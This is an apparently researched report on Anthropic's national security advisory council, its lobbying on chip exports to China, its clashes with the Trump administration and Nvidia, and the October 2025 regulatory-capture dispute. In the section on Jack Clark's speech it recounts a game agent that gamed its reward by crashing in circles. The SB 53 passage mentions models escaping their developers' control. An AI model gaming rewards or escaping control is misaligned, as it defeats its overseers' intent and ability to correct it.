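# Anthropic's national security advisory council and its political strategy in Washington under President Trump

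## The advisory council: members, purpose and political setting

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on August 27, 2025. Its eleven members had held senior positions in Congress, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the departments of Energy and Justice. The council was part of a wider effort to win trust in Washington while publicly disagreeing with President Donald Trump's administration over chip exports and AI regulation. Anthropic's relationship with the administration broke down twice in 2026, first over a Pentagon contract and then over the release of the company's newest models.

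Siblings Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, founded Anthropic with five colleagues. It is a public benefit corporation, which must by law weigh a stated public purpose against its shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock listing, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

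Anthropic depends on Washington in several ways. Federal agencies are customers, and Tarun Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, listed them among Claude's users in Senate testimony. Federal export controls affect how much computing power its Chinese competitors can buy. Congress can set national AI safety rules or bar states from setting their own. Data centers need permits. Legis1, which tracks federal lobbying, found that Anthropic's lobbying priorities in 2025 included faster permitting and funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent agency of the federal body that tests frontier models.

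### Where the company stood in 2025

Jeremy Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*, wrote that the company "started in a hole and kept digging." Dario Amodei had reportedly called Trump "a feudal warlord" in a since-deleted Facebook post urging friends to vote for Kamala Harris, and Daniela Amodei had given money to Harris's campaign. The people who came to shape AI policy under Trump were already wary of regulation that could favor the leading AI companies. David Sacks, later the White House AI czar, warned in 2023 that leading labs would push for regulations only they could comply with, and he made the same argument against Anthropic by name in October 2025. JD Vance, then a senator, told a hearing in July 2024 that he worried early regulation would entrench incumbents.

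Anthropic then hired from the outgoing administration. Ben Buchanan had helped design President Biden's "diffusion rule," a system of AI export controls that Trump dismantled. Elizabeth Kelly had headed the US AI Safety Institute, and Chhabra had coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council. One ordinary explanation is that most people with recent federal experience of frontier AI in early 2025 had gained it under Biden. Conservative critics instead saw a network. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described a Biden technology adviser, Jason Matheny, bringing in staff who went on to push for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. Matheny left the White House in 2022, so the article doesn't bear directly on the three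 hires, but it shows how conservatives viewed such hires.

In March 2025 the company also pulled its legal work from Skadden and Latham & Watkins after both law firms reached settlements with Trump.

Anthropic and the administration still dealt with each other. According to Kahn, Amodei attended an energy event with Trump in Pennsylvania that summer and joined a presidential trip to Japan in the fall, and the company voiced support for the AI Action Plan. But Amodei was not invited to a White House dinner for technology leaders in September or to Trump's state visit to Britain the same month. He told Fortune in October that Anthropic had "lots of friends in the Trump administration" and that it was closer to Trump's views than advisers such as Sacks acknowledged.

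In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million to develop AI tools for defense. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* called it a prototype contract with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and Google, OpenAI and xAI had contracts as well. Anthropic already sold a special line of models to national security customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, these models refuse less often when given classified material, and they handle intelligence documents and foreign languages relevant to national security better. Anthropic was also offering Claude to federal agencies for a token $1.

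### Tasks and members

Anthropic (2025) gave the advisory council three tasks. Members would help find and develop high-impact government uses of AI in areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. They would help the company deepen its partnerships with public institutions. They would also support industry standards for responsible national security work, as part of a "race to the top," Anthropic's phrase for competition in which developers push each other toward better practice. Anthropic intended the council's work to benefit the US government and "closely allied democracies."

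The biographies below come from the announcement, which Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* reprinted.

| Member | Former office | Party or administration |
|---|---|---|
| Roy Blunt | Senator for Missouri; member of the intelligence committee | Republican |
| David S. Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA; Treasury under secretary | Obama and Biden |
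| Richard Fontaine | Foreign policy adviser to Senator John McCain | Republican staff |
| Christopher Fonzone | Head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel; general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence | Obama and Biden |
| Lisa E. Gordon-Hagerty | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration | First Trump |
| Josh Hodges | National security adviser to Speaker Mike Johnson; National Security Council director | Republican staff; first Trump |
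| Jill M. Hruby | Head of the National Nuclear Security Administration; director of Sandia National Laboratories | Biden |
| Mike Kuiken | National security adviser to Senate leader Chuck Schumer | Democratic staff |
| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency | Career civil servant |
| Patrick M. Shanahan | Acting secretary of defense | First Trump |
| Jon Tester | Senator for Montana; chair of the defense appropriations subcommittee | Democrat |

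That makes five people from the Republican side, five from the Democratic side and one career official. Three of the Republicans (Gordon-Hagerty, Hodges and Shanahan) served in the first Trump administration. The count is rough. Fontaine, for instance, counts as a Republican because he spent years working for McCain, who feuded with Trump until his death.

Between them, the members know most of the offices that buy or oversee national security technology. Tester's subcommittee oversaw $800 billion in defense and intelligence spending. Shanahan spent three decades at Boeing before running the Pentagon, and knows how the Pentagon acquires large systems. Cohen, Fonzone and Luber know the intelligence agencies as an executive, a lawyer and a cybersecurity chief, respectively. Gordon-Hagerty and Hruby ran the agency in charge of the nuclear weapons stockpile and its laboratories. One of those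 laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, was already using Claude. Hodges had advised Speaker Johnson, the Republican leader of the House, who still held that post when the council began. Kuiken had advised the Democratic leader of the Senate.

The list includes no one from the second Trump White House or the circle of technology investors around Sacks. Meta, by contrast, hired Dina Powell McCormick, a former Trump deputy national security adviser with close ties to the Trump family, and Kahn noted that Anthropic had made no similar hire. Blunt was on the original list, months before the Pentagon dispute became public, so his seat can't have been a response to it. Kahn nonetheless counted the seat among Anthropic's efforts to make its lobbying friendlier to Trump, in a passage about changes after the dispute. The list also has no civil liberties advocates or AI researchers, either of whom might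 have contributed to standards for responsible use.

### Richard Fontaine's second seat

Ten of the eleven members had no other announced role at the company. The exception was Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust earlier in 2025, and the trust, unlike the council, has power over the company.

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust holds all of the company's Class T shares, which let it elect and remove a number of directors that grew over time. By the S-1 of October 2026, that number was a majority of the board. The shares carry no economic rights. When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, it said that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and that trustees have no financial stake in it and also advise the board and management on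 the benefits and risks of advanced AI.

The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted seven board seats that October: two for the Amodeis, whom common shareholders elect; one for preferred shareholders; and four for the trust, one of them vacant. One of the trust's directors was Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House. He was Anthropic's most senior link to Trump's first term, and as a director he had a vote on the board.

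The trust also has limits. The agreement that governs it isn't public. According to the S-1, the founders' own share class has 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trustees.

Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined the trust, and The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reported the arrival of the physicist Christopher Stubbs in October. By November there were four trustees, so Fontaine had one of four votes in choosing most of the board's members.

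Fontaine's two roles are in some tension. A trustee is supposed to be an independent check on how the company develops and deploys AI, while a council member helps its managers find national security uses for that AI. If the board had to decide whether a military application went too far, Fontaine would have helped choose the directors and might also have advised on the application. No public evidence shows that this happened. The trust's chair, Buddy Shah, defended the appointment by saying that AI increasingly affects global security and the trustees needed someone who understood it, which is reasonable but incomplete. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) criticizes the appointment from the left. Fontaine is also North American executive director of the Trilateral Commission, a private forum of officials, executives and academics, and the article treats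 the trust seat as a sign that the company and the security establishment are merging. On that view, bipartisanship is not reassuring, because both parties' security officials belong to the same establishment.

### Outside posts and conflicts of interest

Several members held other positions related to the government business that Anthropic was pursuing. Shanahan sat on the boards of Leidos, a large defense contractor, and the training company CAE. Blunt sat on the board of Nightwing, a cybersecurity company, and chaired an advisory group at the lobbying firm HB Strategies. The Missouri Times' *U.S. Senator Roy Blunt joining Husch Blackwell Strategies is latest step* described that group's services as policy advice, assessment of a client's "government risk," and help navigating Washington. In a disclosure for the first quarter of 2026, HB Strategies (2026) reported $25,000 from a mining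 company, US Strategic Metals, for work that included lobbying the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the White House. The filing does not concern Anthropic, but it shows that Blunt's firm is paid to lobby some of the offices that Anthropic sells to.

Blunt also had a public post, as chair of the advisory board of the government's geospatial intelligence agency. HB Strategies' *Senator Roy Blunt* (2025), a biography from May of that year, describes him as the current chair, but Anthropic's announcement three months later refers to the post in the past tense.

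Kuiken and Hodges were both members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission when they joined the council. The commission advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China, and Anthropic has a strong interest in what Congress does about chip sales to China. Kuiken became the commission's vice chair for its 2026 report. The commission's *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution* (2026), a witness biography published that February, also gives Chhabra's job at Anthropic. An Anthropic executive was therefore a witness before a commission whose vice chair advised the company. Kuiken's official biography, the commission's *Michael Kuiken*, lists the council seat, a consultancy for founders and investors, and a seat on the board of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group. It isn't known whether Kuiken stepped back from matters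 touching Anthropic.

Gordon-Hagerty had also served on the congressional commission on nuclear strategy. The Taipei Times (2023) carried an investigation that found nine of the commission's twelve members had direct financial ties to contractors who stood to gain from its recommendations, or worked at think tanks with considerable funding from weapons makers. The commission's final report disclosed none of this. The finding does not establish whether Gordon-Hagerty was one of the nine, but ties like these are why outsiders ask for disclosure when former officials hold several advisory posts at once.

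### What the council has done

Anthropic promised more council members "in the coming months" but does not appear to have named any. Its announcement page still listed eleven in September 2026. No departure has become public. The company does not seem to have disclosed whether it pays the members, how often they meet or what they have advised. It has said that trustees hold no stake in Anthropic, but apparently not whether council members do.

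The law doesn't require Anthropic to disclose more about the council, because federal rules on open advisory committees apply to committees that advise the government, and this one advises a company. Lobbying is much easier to follow because lobbyists must file quarterly reports, and no comparable record exists for the council. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) used these reports to show that Anthropic spent $3.1 million in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026. The reports also name the departments of the officials lobbied and the subjects discussed.

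No one has described the council as having formal power. Its role in the announcement is only to help and support, and it fills no board seats.

Tom's Hardware saw the council mainly as a way to sell to the government, by securing Anthropic's place in a national security sector with money and a need for computing power. It expected Anthropic to gain steady contracts, priority access to chips and a hand in public sector standards, at the risk of alienating some users. Much of Anthropic's own announcement fits this view. Finding government uses for Claude and deepening partnerships with agencies are both business development, and the company tied the naming of further members to the progress of those partnerships. Sriram, reporting the launch for Reuters, likewise said the aim was deeper ties with Washington and allied governments, and noted that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced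 such a council.

The timing slightly complicates this reading, because the Pentagon agreement, Claude Gov and the work at Lawrence Livermore all came before the council. The council therefore didn't secure that government work, though it could have helped expand it. Its membership also makes little sense as a bid for Trump's favor, since nearly half its members came from the Democratic side. It looks better suited to Congress and the permanent agencies, which will still be buying software under the next president.

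Anthropic's account of the third task is harder to judge. The council includes two former heads of the nuclear weapons agency and a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency. A developer would want such people if it were worried about models helping to build weapons or break into networks, or if it wanted to sell to those agencies. A published standard with the council's name on it would help to distinguish these motives, but none seems to have appeared in the fifteen months after the launch.

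## The AI Action Plan and the dispute over chip exports to China

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for advice on a national AI strategy. Anthropic (2025) sent a ten-page reply on March 6, based on its forecast that "powerful AI" would arrive as soon as late 2026 or 2027, during Trump's term. The company defined powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It urged the administration to treat the technology as a critical national asset.

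Its requests covered six areas. The table compares them with the *2025 AI Action Plan*, which the administration published on July 23, 2025.

| Area | Anthropic's request, March 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Keep the AI Safety Institute; build federal capacity to test American and foreign models | Has the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models together with developers |
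| Export controls | Control the H20 chip; tighten rules on sales to third countries; fund enforcement | Location checks on chips, closer monitoring of smuggling routes, new controls on parts for chipmaking machines; nothing on the H20 |
| Lab security | Classified channels to the intelligence agencies; faster clearances; security standards for AI computing clusters | Joint work with developers against hackers and insiders; standards for military and intelligence data centers |
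| Energy | 50 more gigawatts of power for AI by 2027; faster permits | Faster permits and use of federal land; no target |
| Government adoption | Find every task where federal staff process text, images, audio or video, and add AI | Access to AI models for all federal staff whose work could benefit |
| Economic monitoring | New census questions on AI use; a study of effects on the tax base | A Labor Department research hub and studies of AI's effect on jobs |

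In its same-day response, Anthropic praised the plan for faster permitting, federal adoption of AI, support for CAISI, and research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and robustness against attack. It also wrote that many of the recommendations "reflect" its March submission. The two documents do overlap, but this is weak evidence of influence, because the White House had received more than 10,000 comments and Anthropic's submission had itself commended Trump for making energy supply a priority from his first day in office.

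Anthropic found that the plan lacked only a transparency standard, under which the leading developers would report publicly on their safety tests and on how they manage catastrophic risks. The administration instead relied on developers to cooperate with CAISI and did not require them to publish anything. Anthropic's own position had changed since March, when it asked the government only to encourage disclosure and said that security testing should become mandatory if evidence of critical risks emerged. It preferred a single national standard but still opposed the proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

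Anthropic's one outright objection concerned the H20, a chip that officials had just agreed to let Nvidia sell to China. The AI Action Plan had called denying advanced computing power to adversaries a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security." Anthropic quoted the line approvingly and asked the administration to apply it to the H20.

### Why the H20 mattered

Earlier American limits capped a chip's raw computing power, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the cap while keeping fast memory. In April 2025 the government began requiring a license for H20 sales to China. In mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses.

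Anthropic's case against the sales began with how a language model produces text. The model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, from memory. When the chip serves a single user, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so the top speed in tokens per second is roughly the memory bandwidth (how much data the chip can read per second) divided by the bytes of weights read per token.

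A chip running a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, must read 70 gigabytes for every token. An H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes a second, which works out to about 57 tokens a second. The table repeats this calculation for other chips, using Nvidia's published specifications and the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimates for Huawei's Ascend 910C.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second (16-bit) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Top speed for one user (tokens per second) |
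|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 57 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 | 3.2 | 46 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 48 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 69 |

The H20 is about 25% ahead of Huawei's chip by this measure, though it has far less raw computing power. It also beats the H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China.

The advantage shrinks in a busy data center, where one reading of the weights can serve many users. Each token takes about two operations per weight, and the H20 performs about 296 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision. That limits it to roughly 2,100 tokens a second across all users, and the Huawei chip would overtake it at around 50 users. Long texts make bandwidth matter more again, because the chip must also read stored results separately for each user's text.

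The newest models, known as reasoning models, write out lengthy working before they answer, and they improve when they have more computing power to do it. The March submission added that generating text quickly also helps in training, because developers now improve models by having them produce huge numbers of trial answers and rewarding the good ones. A chip that is poor at initial training can therefore still help to build a frontier model.

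The last step in Anthropic's argument was that Huawei could not make enough chips, so H20s would fill a shortage that China couldn't fill itself. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler had supplied evidence for this in June 2025, when he told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Anthropic's *2028*, a May 2026 policy paper on competition with China, cited an analysis putting Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The argument about volume is stronger than the one about bandwidth because a Chinese lab that can't get enough Huawei chips gains from every H20 it buys, whichever chip is faster.

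### The case for selling

Nvidia, Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that refusing to sell would do more harm than selling. Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it to another maker's takes time and money. They argued that developers who couldn't buy from Nvidia would switch to Huawei, which could then use the added revenue and the developers' improvements to its software to compete abroad. Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack," and described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Sacks warned against handing Huawei the whole Chinese market.

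Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang still held the core of this view in December 2026. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, lists as his first principle that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology. His second is that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than anyone else.

The argument fitted a wider policy change. CNAS (2025), the think tank that Fontaine runs, described the administration as moving from restricting American AI technology to promoting it overseas. But the AI Action Plan offered exports to countries willing to join an American AI alliance, and selling to China goes well beyond that.

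Anthropic replied that Beijing would pursue self-sufficiency whatever the US sold it. Its 2028 paper pointed out that China's main chip programs began years before the controls, and that Chinese companies still can't make advanced chips or high-bandwidth memory in quantity. The disagreement depends on what holds Huawei back. If it lacks machines that only the US and its allies can supply, extra revenue won't help it much, and withholding Nvidia chips mainly costs America sales. Sacks has the better argument if money and loyal developers would let Huawei work around those shortages within a few years.

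China's response gives some support to both sides. After Washington allowed H20 sales, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. They evidently thought American chips could hold back domestic ones, as Sacks and Lutnick had claimed. But if the authorities can tell companies not to buy American chips, they can also keep those companies from becoming dependent on them.

The administration continued to loosen export controls. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's raw computing power, so the assurance that China was getting only weak chips was no longer true. At Davos that month, Dario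 Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

### The diffusion rule and the quarrel with Nvidia

Anthropic's dispute with Nvidia had begun over a different policy, the Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers: close allies could buy AI chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced limits, and adversaries such as China faced strict controls. Microsoft argued that the rule went further than necessary. Amodei at first showed little interest in it. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) quoted him calling it a "less immediate concern."

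By the end of April, Anthropic was publicly defending the rule. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) asked the Commerce Department to keep it with three changes. Anthropic wanted middle-tier countries with secure data centers to be able to buy more chips under agreements between governments. The rule let buyers in those countries order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a license, and Anthropic wanted a lower limit because smugglers could place repeated orders just below it. It also wanted more money for enforcement. Anthropic credited the first Trump administration with recognizing that AI would be central to competition with China, and warned against delaying the rule past May 15, when it was due to take effect. In May the department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

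To show that smuggling was a serious problem, Anthropic mentioned cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars, shell companies in third countries, processors hidden in fake baby bumps and graphics chips packed with live lobsters. Nvidia responded to the last two examples in a statement quoted in Maginative's *NVIDIA and Anthropic Clash Over AI Chip Export Controls*, saying American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in such ways. Nolan (2025) treated the statement as a public rebuke in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*.

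Nvidia had a point about the examples. Wccftech, a hardware news site that had covered several of the odder seizures, noted that they mostly involved consumer PC parts and doubted that anyone was shipping high-end AI chips with lobsters. But Nvidia's answer did not address the shell companies or the larger cases. Huang went further that month and said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. In June he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of believing that only Anthropic should build AI. Amodei called the accusation an outrageous lie.

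The larger claim, that chips are being smuggled to China, has held up much better than the detail about lobsters. According to Anthropic's 2028 paper, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In November 2026, reports emerged that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned, and the board reinstated him within two weeks. On December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time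 he had acknowledged the smuggling.

Huang did not concede that Nvidia had broken the law. In his written statement, he said he believed that the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire found Huang's answers evasive on the most important question, how many chips reached China.

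McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, also listed warning signs. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centers when Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider in November 2023. It ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, but went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. The suppliers needed no license because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper. This kind of shell company is much closer to what Anthropic warned about in 2025 than to the smuggling Nvidia ridiculed.

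### Anthropic's commercial interest

Chip controls also hold back Anthropic's competitors. Chinese labs sell cheaper models or give them away, and according to the 2028 paper, they are limited mainly by a shortage of computing power. In the paper's favorable scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and Chinese companies don't compete for customers "outside of a narrow group of autocracies." Anthropic presents this as a victory for democracies, but it would also be very good for Anthropic's sales. Particle.news' *Anthropic Warns of 2028 AGI* noted that some analysts immediately called the paper self-serving, and that it came out as Trump was meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing.

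Some of Anthropic's conduct is hard to explain by sales alone. The company says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off customers linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though this also made its models harder for Chinese rivals to copy. Its stance on chip exports also put it at odds with Nvidia, an important supplier that agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company.

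OpenAI is a useful comparison because it would also gain from weaker Chinese competition. In September 2026 the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, asked Congress to drop three export control bills from the annual defense policy bill. Curi (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* that Anthropic quit the group over this request. The council called opposition to the bills the "broad consensus" of its members, which doesn't prove that OpenAI agreed, but of the two companies only Anthropic left.

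The commercial interest is a good reason to check Anthropic's claims, and Nvidia's need checking too, because it earns money on every chip it sells to China. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* went further, arguing that Anthropic treats its views on China as religious doctrine and won't consider contrary evidence. That is too strong, since the 2028 paper does respond to the argument that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. But its account of the controls is hard to test, because Anthropic credits them when Chinese labs lag and blames smuggling and distillation (training one model on another's outputs) when the labs keep up.

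In July 2026, Chhabra estimated the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). If he is right, distillation has cut the lead by about half, and chip controls alone won't restore it. Anthropic responds that distillation itself takes a lot of computing power.

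### Which requests the government adopted

The clearest match came on November 16, 2026, when the Commerce Department issued a rule on renting chips. Until then, Chinese companies could legally use American chips they weren't allowed to buy, as long as the chips were in someone else's data center abroad. The 2028 paper had asked the government to close this gap. Under the new rule, suppliers need a license to send advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than the computing power of about 760 H100s.

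The rule also requires licenses for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. For those five countries, it is stricter than the lower threshold Anthropic had asked for in 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) noted that the rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its controls on model weights. Anthropic had asked for restrictions on certain weights in March 2025. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that the administration imposed export controls on the company's newest models in June 2026.

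Nothing public shows that Anthropic's lobbying produced the November rule. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. The timing suggests another cause, since Huang had resigned the week before (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026) reported that lawmakers of both parties cited the allegations against him as a reason for tighter controls.

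The government imposed the H20 license requirement in April 2025, a month after Anthropic asked for it, but officials had reversed course by July. The leaders of the House committee on China had made the same request in January. Anthropic's request on testing fared better. The administration kept the AI Safety Institute, renaming it CAISI, and it still evaluates frontier models. The 2028 paper also called for action against distillation and for the promotion of American AI exports, but the White House had begun work on both before the paper appeared.

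Anthropic's remaining chip requests are in three bills before Congress, the same bills that led it to leave the trade group. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review licenses for sales of sensitive chips to adversaries. The Chip Security Act would make companies track their AI chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. According to Curi, the conservative groups Heritage Action and American Compass backed the bills, and the Senate added them to its defense bill after the White House provided technical help. None had become law by December 5. At that time, McGuire expected Congress to pass three measures strengthening export controls by the end of the year, including AI OVERWATCH and MATCH. He wrote that AI OVERWATCH would bar sales of Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months.

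## The regulatory capture accusation of October 2025

On October 13, 2025, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and its head of policy, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the text of a talk he had given at a conference in Berkeley. He compared people today to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark wrote that people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine." He said he was "deeply afraid."

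Some of his reasons were technical. Anthropic's latest model sometimes acted as though it knew it was an AI system, and such models had begun to contribute code to the tools that train their successors. Clark recalled an experiment from 2016, when he and Dario Amodei both worked at OpenAI. A program they had trained on a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more points than finishing the race. Clark thought developers still had not solved this problem. His policy requests were milder than his language. He wanted AI companies to listen to people's worries, and he wanted the public to make the companies publish data on jobs, mental health and systems that pursue the wrong goals.

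David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, answered on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Gizmodo focused more on Sacks's own position as a technology investor advising the government on AI. In *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, a Bloomberg column of October 15, Lee (2025) saw the post as the latest sign of frustration that had been building for months.

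Sacks denied that he was targeting the company. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Sacks pointed to the White House's recent approval of Claude for government use. He argued that Anthropic's government affairs and media strategy was to cast itself as the administration's "foe." Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had helped write the AI Action Plan, accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country."

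The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Sacks called Hoffman a funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks's reply.

Amodei responded on October 21 with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He listed the Pentagon agreement, the $1 offer to federal agencies, Claude's use on classified networks, the company's praise for the AI Action Plan, and the former Trump officials on the advisory council. Anthropic executives had also attended White House events on health care and AI education. He quoted Vice President Vance approvingly and cited a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found an earlier Claude model less politically biased than most competitors'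 models.

This evidence is stronger against the charge that Anthropic was the administration's foe than against the charge of regulatory capture. A company can sell software to the government, attend its events and still lobby for rules that hurt competitors. Sacks also had evidence for his description, including Amodei's "feudal warlord" remark, the hiring of Biden officials and Anthropic's public opposition to two of the administration's main AI policies. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) noted that Amodei's statement changed none of the company's positions.

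### The state-law moratorium and SB 53

The underlying dispute was about whether states should regulate AI. In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package. It would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters feared that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Amodei called the moratorium "too blunt," according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*, and proposed a federal transparency standard. He objected that the moratorium would block state action without replacing it with a federal rule.

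The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Amodei cited the vote to show that Anthropic's view was mainstream, but the margin exaggerates opposition to the moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

Anthropic (2025) then endorsed SB 53, a California AI safety bill, on September 8. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of experts for recommendations. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry them out. Nolan noted that no other major AI lab endorsed the bill. It became law on September 29.

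SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer above that line counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must:

- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model;
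- send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally;
- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to create weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

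Amodei described the law as exempting every company with less than $500 million in revenue, which is nearly right. A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must still protect whistleblowers, report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses. But only large developers can be fined under the law for breaking the disclosure and reporting rules.

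### How regulatory capture works

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They can do this by winning over the agency that enforces the rules or by supporting rules that are harder on competitors. Sacks accused Anthropic of the latter. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) summarized the charge as Anthropic using fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from startups and open-source models.

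The mechanism depends on fixed costs. Suppose a rule costs every developer $5 million a year for lawyers, testers and reports. A startup with $50 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, while a company with $5 billion would spend 0.1%. The large company might welcome the rule even though it also pays.

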